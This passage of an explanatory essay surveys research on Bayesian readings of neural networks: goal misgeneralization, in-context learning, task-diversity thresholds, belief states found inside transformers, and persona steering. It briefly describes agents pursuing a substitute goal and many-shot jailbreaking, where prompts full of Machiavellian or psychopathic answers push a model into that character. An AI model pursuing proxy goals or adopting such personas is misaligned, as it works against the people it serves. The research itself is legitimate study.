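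During training, an agent could earn full reward without detecting the coin. More varied levels can change this. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere.

A few informative levels aren't always enough, though. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether they are enough depends on how precisely the training optimises. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may well stop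 at that agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the paper's experiments with a simulated mouse in a maze. In two of three environments, agents kept pursuing the substitute until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal, while 1% was enough in the third.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible score. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it sees more of these levels until it changes its behaviour. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In Bayesian terms, the method replaces the fixed prior over tasks with one that concentrates on the tasks where the agent makes mistakes.

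The practical versions helped in most cases. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, all of them produced agents that went to the cheese. But one did worse than ordinary training in a more complex maze with keys and chests, because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs a way to produce levels where the cheese is away from the corner. When the training levels included none, it worked only if its random edits could move the cheese. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, since the method trains the agent to pursue whatever is rewarded there.

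## Transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt

Researchers trained the networks in the last section on families of short tasks to teach them to adapt. Large language models also adapt, although they train mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and continue with "Polish". Nobody changed its weights to teach it this pattern. Researchers call this kind of adaptation *in-context learning*.

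Large language models are *transformers*, networks that can use every earlier word in the input to predict the next one. Much of the best evidence about in-context learning comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, because researchers then know what the prior should be.

### A hidden concept behind the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents stick to one kind of content, which they call a *concept*. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to work out which concept it follows. The model can treat a prompt in the same way:

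P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. This is the posterior predictive distribution again, with concepts in place of coin biases.

Prompts don't look much like documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples can be misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the right concept still becomes the most probable, provided that each example favours it by more than a join can favour any other. Suppose the right concept is nationality, with starting odds of 1:9 against occupation. If each example favours nationality by 20:1 and each join favours occupation by at most 5:1, every example improves the odds at least fourfold. After three examples they are at least 64:9, or about 7:1.

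The theorem assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 artificial documents that followed five concepts. Both kinds of network did better with more examples and with longer ones. Transformers trained on a single concept or on random text didn't learn from prompts at all. Transformers trained on all five concepts failed when the prompts followed a new concept, as would any Bayesian whose prior gave that concept zero probability.

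Other results show that a model's loss on documents is a poor guide to its accuracy on prompts. One LSTM predicted new documents slightly worse than a 12-layer transformer did (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33), but it answered 96% of prompts correctly, compared with the transformer's 81%. Reordering the four examples in a prompt could also change a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

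This is an account of prediction only, since the hidden variable is a fact about the text, such as whether it lists nationalities.

### Few training tasks or many

If in-context learning only selects among concepts from training, a transformer should never learn a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks whose Bayesian solutions are easy to calculate. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The transformer saw an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and had to predict the output y = w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. Its prompt included up to 16 worked examples of the same task.

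The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and trained the transformer only on those. They scored it by squared error, so the best prediction was the posterior mean. For someone who knows that the task is one of the M training tasks, each equally likely, the best estimate of w is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Each training task wᵢ gets a weight pᵢ that depends on how well it fits the examples so far. For someone who thinks that w could be any list of numbers from the Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is instead

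ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this *ridge regression*. It fits the examples as closely as possible, with a slight pull towards zero. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the first solution the *memorizing predictor* and the second the *generalizing predictor*.

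The memorizing and generalizing predictors can disagree badly about a new task. Suppose each input is a single number and the only training tasks were lines with slopes of 1 and −1. The new task is a line with a slope of 0.25, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.25. The memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.76, and the generalizing predictor estimates 0.20. After 16 examples like this one, their estimates are 1.00 and 0.25. The extra examples lead the memorizing predictor to assign almost all its probability to a slope of 1, because its prior gave no probability to a slope of 0.25.

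When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. It did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, until it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

This change was gradual, but the researchers found a sharper threshold by training on more sequences from the same set of tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor. Above it, the extra training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though it still saw only the same tasks. They report these thresholds:

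| Transformer | Numbers in each input | Threshold, in training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers) | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Main (8 layers) | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Large (12 layers) | 8 | About 16,384 |
| Large (12 layers) | 16 | About 32,768 |
| Large (12 layers) | 32 | About 65,536 |

For the large transformer, doubling the length of the input roughly doubled the threshold. This increase is surprisingly small, given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with input length.

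Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorizing predictor's stored tasks by whatever amount made it best at new ones, and the transformer still did better. This suggests that the transformer was not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. A lack of training doesn't seem to explain the threshold either, since training the small transformer for four times as long, up to two million steps, didn't move the threshold.

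### Which prior makes it Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer "non-Bayesian" above the threshold, meaning that it isn't Bayesian with respect to the M training tasks. The memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss, so by the argument in the last section, a network that fully minimised its loss should have learned to make the same predictions as that predictor. But ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a Gaussian prior, so the transformer's predictions are Bayesian or non-Bayesian depending on which prior we compare them with.

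The prior also determines what we should expect on a new task. The transformer should fail on the line with a slope of 0.25 if its prior is the list of training tasks, and succeed if its prior is Gaussian. Knowing only that the transformer is approximately Bayesian isn't enough to predict which will happen. Someone who also knew the training data and the loss would have had good reason to predict failure, but that prediction would have been wrong above the threshold.

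A transformer above the threshold gives up some accuracy on the tasks it was scored on and gains accuracy on tasks that nobody scored. This may happen because ridge regression is easier to learn than a list of 30,000 tasks. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the transformer has acquired a goal of its own.

### Why generalization can be temporary

Wurgaft and colleagues turn this explanation into a formula. They describe training as a contest between the two predictors, which begins with a bias towards the simpler one:

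log odds of memorizing over generalizing = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and the memorizing predictor's compressed file is longer because it has to store every task. They fit γ, α and a third constant, which sets how heavily complexity counts. The formula then predicts that the transformer's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

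Early in training, the penalty dominates and the transformer generalizes. But the memorizing predictor nearly always has a slightly lower training loss, and this advantage builds up until it outweighs the penalty. As a result, the transformer first learns to solve new tasks and then loses the ability with more training on the same data, a pattern called *transient generalization*.

For example, if α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.01 and ΔC is 10, the odds are even when 0.01 × √N = 10, which happens after a million steps. If more training tasks double ΔC to 20, the switch takes four million steps. It will probably take even longer, because more training tasks also make the two predictors' answers more similar, which reduces ΔL. If ΔL gets close enough to zero, the switch may never happen.

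The formula predicts the transformer's behaviour well with only three free constants. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the constants on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then used the formula to predict the transformer's outputs for others. In regression, the predictions accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The time before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula implies. Networks with wider layers memorized more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

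The two groups disagree about what happens with many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that more training only brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, so the threshold might mark the point where the switch to memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained. The drift is fairly clear in their urn task, but no finite experiment can establish that a network will never switch. Their formula so far covers only sequences from the training tasks, while whether a network has memorized those tasks matters most on new ones.

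Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and they are right. Their account also bears on how we attribute goals, because the transformer's training objective is the same before and after the switch, but its behaviour on new tasks changes completely. So if a network starts to behave differently in new situations partway through training, that alone is not evidence that it has acquired a different goal.

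### Recovering a prior from a model's own output

All these comparisons use the transformer's predictions, and different posteriors can yield the same prediction. For example, the distributions Beta(6, 28) and Beta(60, 280) from the first section both give heads a probability of 0.18 on the next toss. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, get round this by letting the model continue the sequence for a long time. Their method, *predictive Monte Carlo*, has four steps:

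1. Give the model a prompt, such as 32 tosses with 5 heads.
2. Let it generate a toss from its own forecast, add that toss to the prompt, and continue until the sequence is long.
3. Record the proportion of heads in the whole sequence.
4. Start again from the original prompt, many times over.

If the model treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, each long run amounts to drawing a bias from its posterior and then tossing a coin with that bias. The recorded proportions therefore follow the posterior distribution. Their standard deviation should be about 0.06 for Beta(6, 28) and about 0.02 for Beta(60, 280). Runs that start from an empty prompt give the prior in the same way.

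Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and gave it this prompt. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and the posterior was close to Beta(6, 28). This is stronger evidence for the behavioural reading than accurate forecasts of the next toss would be, because a model with the wrong spread of beliefs would have failed this test.

They then applied the method to regression, urns and *Markov chains*, sequences in which the next symbol depends on the current one. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization appeared in the recovered posteriors. With 32 training tasks, for example, the regression transformer's posterior first resembled the generalizing predictor's and later the memorizing predictor's. In the urn task, the recovered posterior showed the shift that came with more training tasks, which comparing forecasts at the chosen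 prompt length had not shown.

The method worked less well when the regression transformer faced a new task after training on only eight tasks. The posterior it recovered matched neither predictor's. Perhaps the transformer does something else on new tasks, or perhaps the method isn't valid there, since it assumes that the transformer treats the order of the examples as irrelevant, at least in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, and the conditions that would settle it are hard to check.

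The word "believe" in their title is a little strong, because the method recovers only the posterior that a model's outputs imply. That posterior is also about coins or regression tasks. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a transformer on a mixture of personas and tracking its posterior over them. That posterior would be more relevant to how models behave towards people.

### Testing language models on their own continuations

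Researchers can test whether a large language model's forecasts are consistent with *some* prior, even though nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on much of the internet. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the *martingale property*, which says that the forecast for the next observation should equal the forecast for any later one. If the model generates the observations in between, its forecast should, on average, stay the same.

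Take a coin with a uniform prior that has landed heads once. The Bayesian forecast for heads is 2/3. Now invent a second toss from that forecast. It lands heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Inventing the toss didn't change the average forecast, because it added no information. A forecaster that overreacted to the invented head and moved to 0.9 would average about 0.77. It would have become more confident of heads by learning from its own guesses. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

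They give the example of a drug company that pauses to review a trial after 50 of 100 patients. To help decide whether to end the trial early, the company uses a language model to generate results for the other 50 patients many times. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for these patients can depend on the order in which it generates their results, although that order has nothing to do with whether the drug works.

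Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin tosses and had it generate either 25 or 100 more. In the shorter runs, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. In the longer runs, more models fell outside it. When the data were numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from it in a test with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

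A further test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. The spread of a Bayesian's posterior should roughly halve when the number of tosses quadruples. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Long runs are a harsh test for an approximately Bayesian model, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept most runs short and removed outliers. Failures on short runs are therefore more serious than failures on long ones, though all six models are now several years old, and newer models may do better.

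Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, but their tests support only the narrower conclusion that these models aren't Bayesians who treat the order of the data as irrelevant. Suppose Ada has seen 40 heads in 50 tosses but thinks that someone may soon swap the coin for a fair one. She should expect heads more strongly on the next toss than on the hundredth, so she violates the martingale property while following Bayes' rule. A language model is trained on plenty of text in which order matters, so it may not treat order as irrelevant in a list of tosses. This explanation wouldn't help the drug company, which needs a model that makes the right assumption about patients.

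Passing the test wouldn't show much about a model's goals either. A program that forecasts 0.5 for every toss passes perfectly.

### How much do order effects cost?

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that language models violate these conditions, but argues that the violations matter only as far as they make predictions worse, measured by log loss. If a model's forecast depends on the order of its examples, the model's average loss equals the loss it would have if it averaged its forecasts over all the orders, plus an extra loss from using just one order.

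Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and a model forecasts 0.7 given the tosses in one order and 0.5 given them in another. The average of the two is 0.6, so the model is Bayesian "in expectation". Using only one order adds about 0.03 bits of log loss per toss on average.

Chlon and colleagues measured the total gap between the Bayesian forecast and the forecasts of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They first mixed 1% random guessing into the forecasts to avoid extreme penalties. After 256 coin tosses, the gap was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

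These gaps are small if the aim is to compress data. But in the example, a gap of 0.03 bits corresponded to forecasts 20 percentage points apart, which could easily change a decision about a drug trial. And after 256 tosses, the raw frequency of heads is almost the same as the Bayesian forecast, so matching it at that point is weak evidence of Bayesian updating.

A better test is to compare frequency-based and Bayesian forecasts after only a few observations. A forecaster that uses raw frequencies gives a probability of zero to any symbol it hasn't seen, while a Bayesian still gives it some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, most clearly when there were few examples. So the models have something like a prior, although their forecasts still depend on the order of the examples.

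The two papers are compatible. Falck and colleagues ask whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, and Chlon and colleagues ask how much worse they are than a Bayesian's. A model can have a low loss on each real observation, and its forecasts can still drift when it repeatedly adds its own guesses to the data.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a simplified transformer that averages over its examples, so their order doesn't affect its predictions. They split its expected squared error into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The other part is the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid. If the posterior mean is 0.2 with a variance of 0.04 and the network predicts 0.3, the expected error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

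This split holds for any predictor, however bad, so it doesn't show that a network is Bayesian. The more substantial result is an upper limit on the Bayes gap. This limit shrinks as the network gets more and longer training prompts, provided it has enough internal features to use them. Wakayama and Suzuki also show that when the inputs differ from those in training, only the Bayes gap gets worse, by an amount proportional to the size of the shift. The guarantee that the network is approximately Bayesian therefore weakens outside the training distribution.

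### Predicting a transformer's mistakes

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, October 2026) shows how much a Bayesian description can predict when researchers know the prior. Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on sequences, drawing new hidden parameters each time. This left no fixed list of tasks to memorize, which removes the ambiguity found in the regression experiments. They calculated what a Bayesian with the training prior would do in situations that were not in the transformer's training data, and checked whether the transformer did the same.

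In one set of sequences, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of features, such as one of eight shapes and one of eight colours. Shape and colour each followed their own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn only two 8 × 8 tables of probabilities for each sequence, instead of one 64 × 64 table.

The researchers then scrambled the labels, so that shape and colour as the transformer had learned them no longer varied independently. A Bayesian certain of the old structure would never recover. Feder and Urbanke calculated that in the long run it would lose 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the true probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian's actual loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

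Next, they changed the rules partway through a sequence. Replacing both tables should have increased a Bayesian's loss at the end of the sequence by 0.345 bits per symbol, twice the increase from replacing one. The transformer's loss increased by 0.350 bits. Any predictor that treats shape and colour separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the doubling is mainly evidence that the transformer had learned the structure. The similar size of the increases is better evidence that it also updated like a Bayesian.

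These results support the behavioural reading. The Bayesian model predicted how large the transformer's errors would be in new situations, which someone couldn't have done by assuming only that the transformer was trying to predict well. But Feder and Urbanke caution that matching losses don't establish that a transformer computes a posterior. They also expect the match to fail when training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and the text that language models learn from probably isn't.

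### Prompts as evidence, steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) extends the same reasoning from coin biases, regression tasks and kinds of document to personas, the characters that a language model can simulate. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta, whether it would say various statements. The prompt also contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as a particular character would. The characters included a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two with nihilistic views.

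The researchers also used *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations directly. They calculated the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, one that matched the character and one that didn't. They then added some multiple m of this difference to the model's activations while it answered. In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence about which character is speaking, and steering changes the prior:

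log odds of the character = am + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds with no examples or steering, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's answers. The formula makes three predictions. The probability of answering in character should follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and another S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The two effects should also add up in log odds, so that stronger steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach even odds:

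N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For instance, suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to have a 50% chance of answering in character. With four examples, the chance is only 12%. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model needs only four examples to reach 50%, and if steering subtracts 2, the model needs 36. This kind of sudden change matters for safety because users can get a model to misbehave by filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, which is called many-shot jailbreaking.

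All three predictions held up well. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to some strengths of steering and predicted the average answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the number of examples needed to reach even odds was 0.97. The formula failed when steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini. Where steering did work, it usually worked in only one or a few layers.

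Steering adds a constant to the log odds. A change in the prior would do this, but so would a fixed amount of extra evidence or a preference, so the formula's success doesn't establish that steering changes a *prior*. For example, if the model chose answers by the exponential rule that described Fay's choice of drink, making in-character answers worth 2 points more to it would also add 2 to the log odds when β is 1. We can't tell from the answers alone whether steering changed which character the model simulates or how much it favours that character's answers.

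This study bears more directly on aims than the others, because a character has aims. If the prompt makes a Machiavellian character more probable, we should expect more manipulative answers, and the formula predicts roughly how many examples it will take for them to start. But the study tested only whether the model agreed with statements. To find out whether the character's aims also guide the model's actions, researchers would have to give it tasks in which a manipulative agent would act differently from a helpful one, and check whether its actions change after the same number of examples as its answers.

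## Belief states found inside transformers

Most of the evidence about in-context learning comes from a model's outputs, so it can't show whether the model represents a posterior internally. To look for one, researchers need to know what values it should have. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences are useful here too, because researchers can calculate the exact posterior at every step.

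### Where is Hugo?

Many of these sequences come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process with a state that nobody observes directly. At each step the state may change, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The process also produces a visible symbol at each step, which gives some clue to the state.

Suppose Hugo is travelling between Naples, Valencia and Lisbon. Each day he stays where he is with probability 0.7, or moves to each of the other two cities with probability 0.15. Every evening he posts a photo of his dinner. It shows the local dish (pizza, paella or salt cod) 60% of the time and each of the other two dishes 20% of the time. His sister sees only the photos.

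At first she gives each city a probability of 1/3. A photo of pizza raises Naples to 0.6 and leaves 0.2 for each of the others. The next day she has to allow for travel before she looks at the new photo. The probability that Hugo is now in Naples is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and each of the other cities gets 0.26. The photo shows pizza again, so she multiplies these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them to sum to 1. Naples is now at about 0.73 and the others at about 0.13 each.

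In general, if η(i) is the current probability of state i and x is the new symbol, the new belief state is

η′(j) ∝ Σᵢ η(i) × P(j, x | i)

where P(j, x | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and producing x.

We can plot each of her beliefs as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one city. She starts in the centre, and each photo moves her to a new point. After five days there are 243 possible sequences of photos. If we plot the belief each sequence leads to, the points form three smaller, distorted copies of the whole pattern, one for each possible latest photo. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible photo the day before, and so on. This pattern is a fractal, and we wouldn't expect to find it in a neural network by accident.

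### Finding the fractal

At each position in a sequence, a transformer has a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of a process like Hugo's, known as Mess3. They then fitted a linear probe to its 64 activations:

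b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of activations, b is the exact Bayesian belief after the same symbols, and W and c are constants chosen to minimize the squared error. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so it can't do much inference of its own.

Using the probe, the researchers found a flat slice of the 64-dimensional space in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

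But in Mess3, the forecast for the next symbol determines the belief, so a network that stored only that forecast would produce the same fractal. A better test is a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but predicting the third requires knowing both. A good predictor therefore has to remember the first bit for one step before it becomes useful.

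The transformer's activations kept such beliefs apart. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the exact beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. The theory didn't guarantee that it would appear at all. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

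They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

### How attention approximates the update

Hugo's sister starts each day from yesterday's belief. An attention head can't work this way, because it processes all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what Bayesian updating would look like under this constraint. The head can start from the prior and add a separate correction for each photo, as though that photo were the only one:

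P(city today) + Σ [P(city today | one photo) − P(city today)]

Today's pizza adds 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27 to the probability of Naples. Yesterday's pizza adds only 0.15, because Hugo may have moved since. Added to the starting probability of 0.33, these give 0.75, close to the exact answer of 0.73. But after a long run of pizzas, the sum reaches 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82. If the local dish appeared 70% of the time, the sum would reach 1.15, and a probability can't exceed 1.

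This *constrained belief update* predicts the network's inner workings in some detail. If x is the chance of moving to any particular other city, a photo's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x each day. For Hugo that factor is 0.55, so a photo from three days ago has about a sixth of the influence of today's. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a process with exactly these probabilities. Its attention weights decayed at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols had appeared. The symbols' contributions pointed towards the three corners of the triangle.

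After the attention step, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained update predicts, which looks quite different from the exact one. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then warped this fractal into the exact one.

The theory also predicts when one attention head won't be enough. Suppose Hugo never spends two days in a row in the same city. Pizza yesterday is evidence *against* his being in Naples today, while pizza two days ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't both add and subtract. As predicted, transformers with one head learned a distorted pattern and made worse forecasts, while those with two heads used one to add and the other to subtract.

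This is unusually good evidence about an algorithm, because the researchers derived it from the statistics of the training data before finding it in the weights. For the first two positions, however, part of the representation had the opposite of the predicted sign, and nobody yet knows why. The fit also worsened when the symbols were much more informative than Hugo's photos.

Under Xue and Rahnev's strict definition, this network wouldn't count as Bayesian, because it approximates the result of Bayes' rule without applying the rule. At every position, it calculates something close to the exact posterior afresh from the symbols, rather than revising a stored belief.

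### Separate beliefs about two agents

A joint belief about 20 yes-or-no facts assigns a probability to every combination of them, which takes more than a million numbers, but if the facts are independent, 20 numbers are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers tend to store separate, smaller beliefs even when a joint one would be more accurate. In November 2026, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this idea to agents that respond to each other in *Beliefs in Feedback*.

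Suppose Iris and Jack are haggling by text over a bicycle. Iris may be keen or lukewarm, and Jack may be in a hurry to sell or happy to wait. Someone who reads every message can keep two separate probabilities, say 0.7 that Iris is keen and 0.4 that Jack is in a hurry. Because each person's state of mind affects the other only through messages the reader sees, the two beliefs stay independent if they start that way, and the reader can update each one separately.

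Ehrlich and colleagues proved this for agents modeled as *transducers*, machines that respond to each input at random, with probabilities that depend on a hidden memory. They then connected pairs of transducers in a loop and trained four-layer transformers to predict the exchange. In the main experiment, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents on new sequences with an R² of at least 0.992.

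That figure is less impressive than it looks, because probes on an untrained network already reached at least 0.83 when the order of the agents was swapped. As with the untrained LSTMs, random weights can preserve a lot of information about a short sequence.

*Belief patching* is a better test. The researchers took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the network's last layer, leaving the belief about the other agent alone. They then compared the network's forecast with that of an exact Bayesian who held the same mixture of beliefs. The edit reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's forecast and this target by about 98%. When they moved a belief only part of the way towards its new value, the forecast also moved part of the way and stayed close to the one given by Bayes' rule.

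Many of these mixed beliefs couldn't have come from any real sequence, so the network can't have been looking up memorised forecasts, and the belief must help to cause the output. However, the edit was made after the last layer, so it tested only how the network turns a belief into a forecast, not whether changing one belief would affect the next belief.

Patching also sometimes failed in two loops where one agent was a simple two-state machine called "sns". Edits there closed 69% to 90% of the gap in three cases, but in a fourth they left the forecast 41% farther from the target than it was without an edit. These networks had learned to predict almost optimally, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a belief that researchers can edit separately. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why the edits failed.

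They also found that a probe can be misleading about where to intervene. The directions it reads sometimes correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. Their edits worked only when they fitted a second map, from beliefs to activations.

Separate beliefs save a lot of space as the number of agents grows. In a five-agent version of the game of telephone, a joint belief could require 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs would require only 40. Capturing 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about one-eleventh of the dimensions that joint beliefs would have needed.

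But the reader can keep its beliefs about the two agents separate only if it sees everything they exchange. If Jack's messages are missing and Iris suddenly raises her offer, either she is keen or Jack has been holding out. Learning that she is lukewarm would then make it less likely that Jack is in a hurry. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on exchanges with one side hidden. Capturing 95% of the variation in their activations took about 27 dimensions on average, compared with 16 for transformers that saw both sides.

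### Agents that may not be there

It is tempting to conclude that if a network stores two separate beliefs, it has discovered two agents. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that *any* process with two streams of symbols can be presented as two agents in a feedback loop. The proof splits each step in two:

P(x, y | past) = P(y | past) × P(x | y, past)

One agent produces y in response to the earlier x's, and the other produces x in response to y. Each can have as much memory as it needs. Daily rainfall and umbrella sales would fit this description, even though umbrella sales don't affect the rain.

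The theorem resembles the proof that every system can be assigned beliefs and goals in some permissible way. Ehrlich and colleagues sensibly conclude that the useful question is how complex the agents have to be. For Iris and Jack, two small machines replace a larger one. If one of the supposed agents had to remember the whole history of the exchange, describing it as an agent wouldn't simplify anything.

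Even a compact description may not be unique. The researchers can choose which agent acts first and how to pair up the messages, and they don't know which of the possible descriptions a transformer would tend to use. They also give an example in which the order matters a great deal. Suppose Iris texts "heads" or "tails" at random, and Jack always repeats her last message. Someone who lined up their messages without knowing who was copying whom might conclude that Iris could predict Jack's.

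A transducer also describes only what an agent does. As long as the fines stay the same, Cleo, Dan and Eve, the three goalkeepers, could all be the same transducer. A network wouldn't need to distinguish them to learn to predict their dives perfectly, and reading its belief states wouldn't reveal what any of them wanted.

### From toy processes to large models

Language models may be able to work out a process like Hugo's dinners from a long prompt, even though they never trained on it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those before.

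The models' forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four process families, the activations contained clearly more information about the beliefs than the next-letter forecast could explain.

Some of that accuracy is probably an artefact, because in most cases probes also did surprisingly well on simplified sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. The models' forecasts were also less impressive. The main model's were typically about as accurate as forecasts based on only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

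Writing a new belief into the last ten positions moved the forecast towards what that belief implied, but random beliefs had no such effect. The edits worked best in the last third of the layers. After edits to early layers, later layers often restored the original forecast. This makes sense if a transformer keeps recalculating its beliefs from the text, as Piotrowski and colleagues' account suggests.

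Balcells and colleagues note that their edits may have worked by changing only the forecast of the next letter, which is part of every belief about the hidden state. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They also chose fairly predictable processes, and the results may not hold for others.

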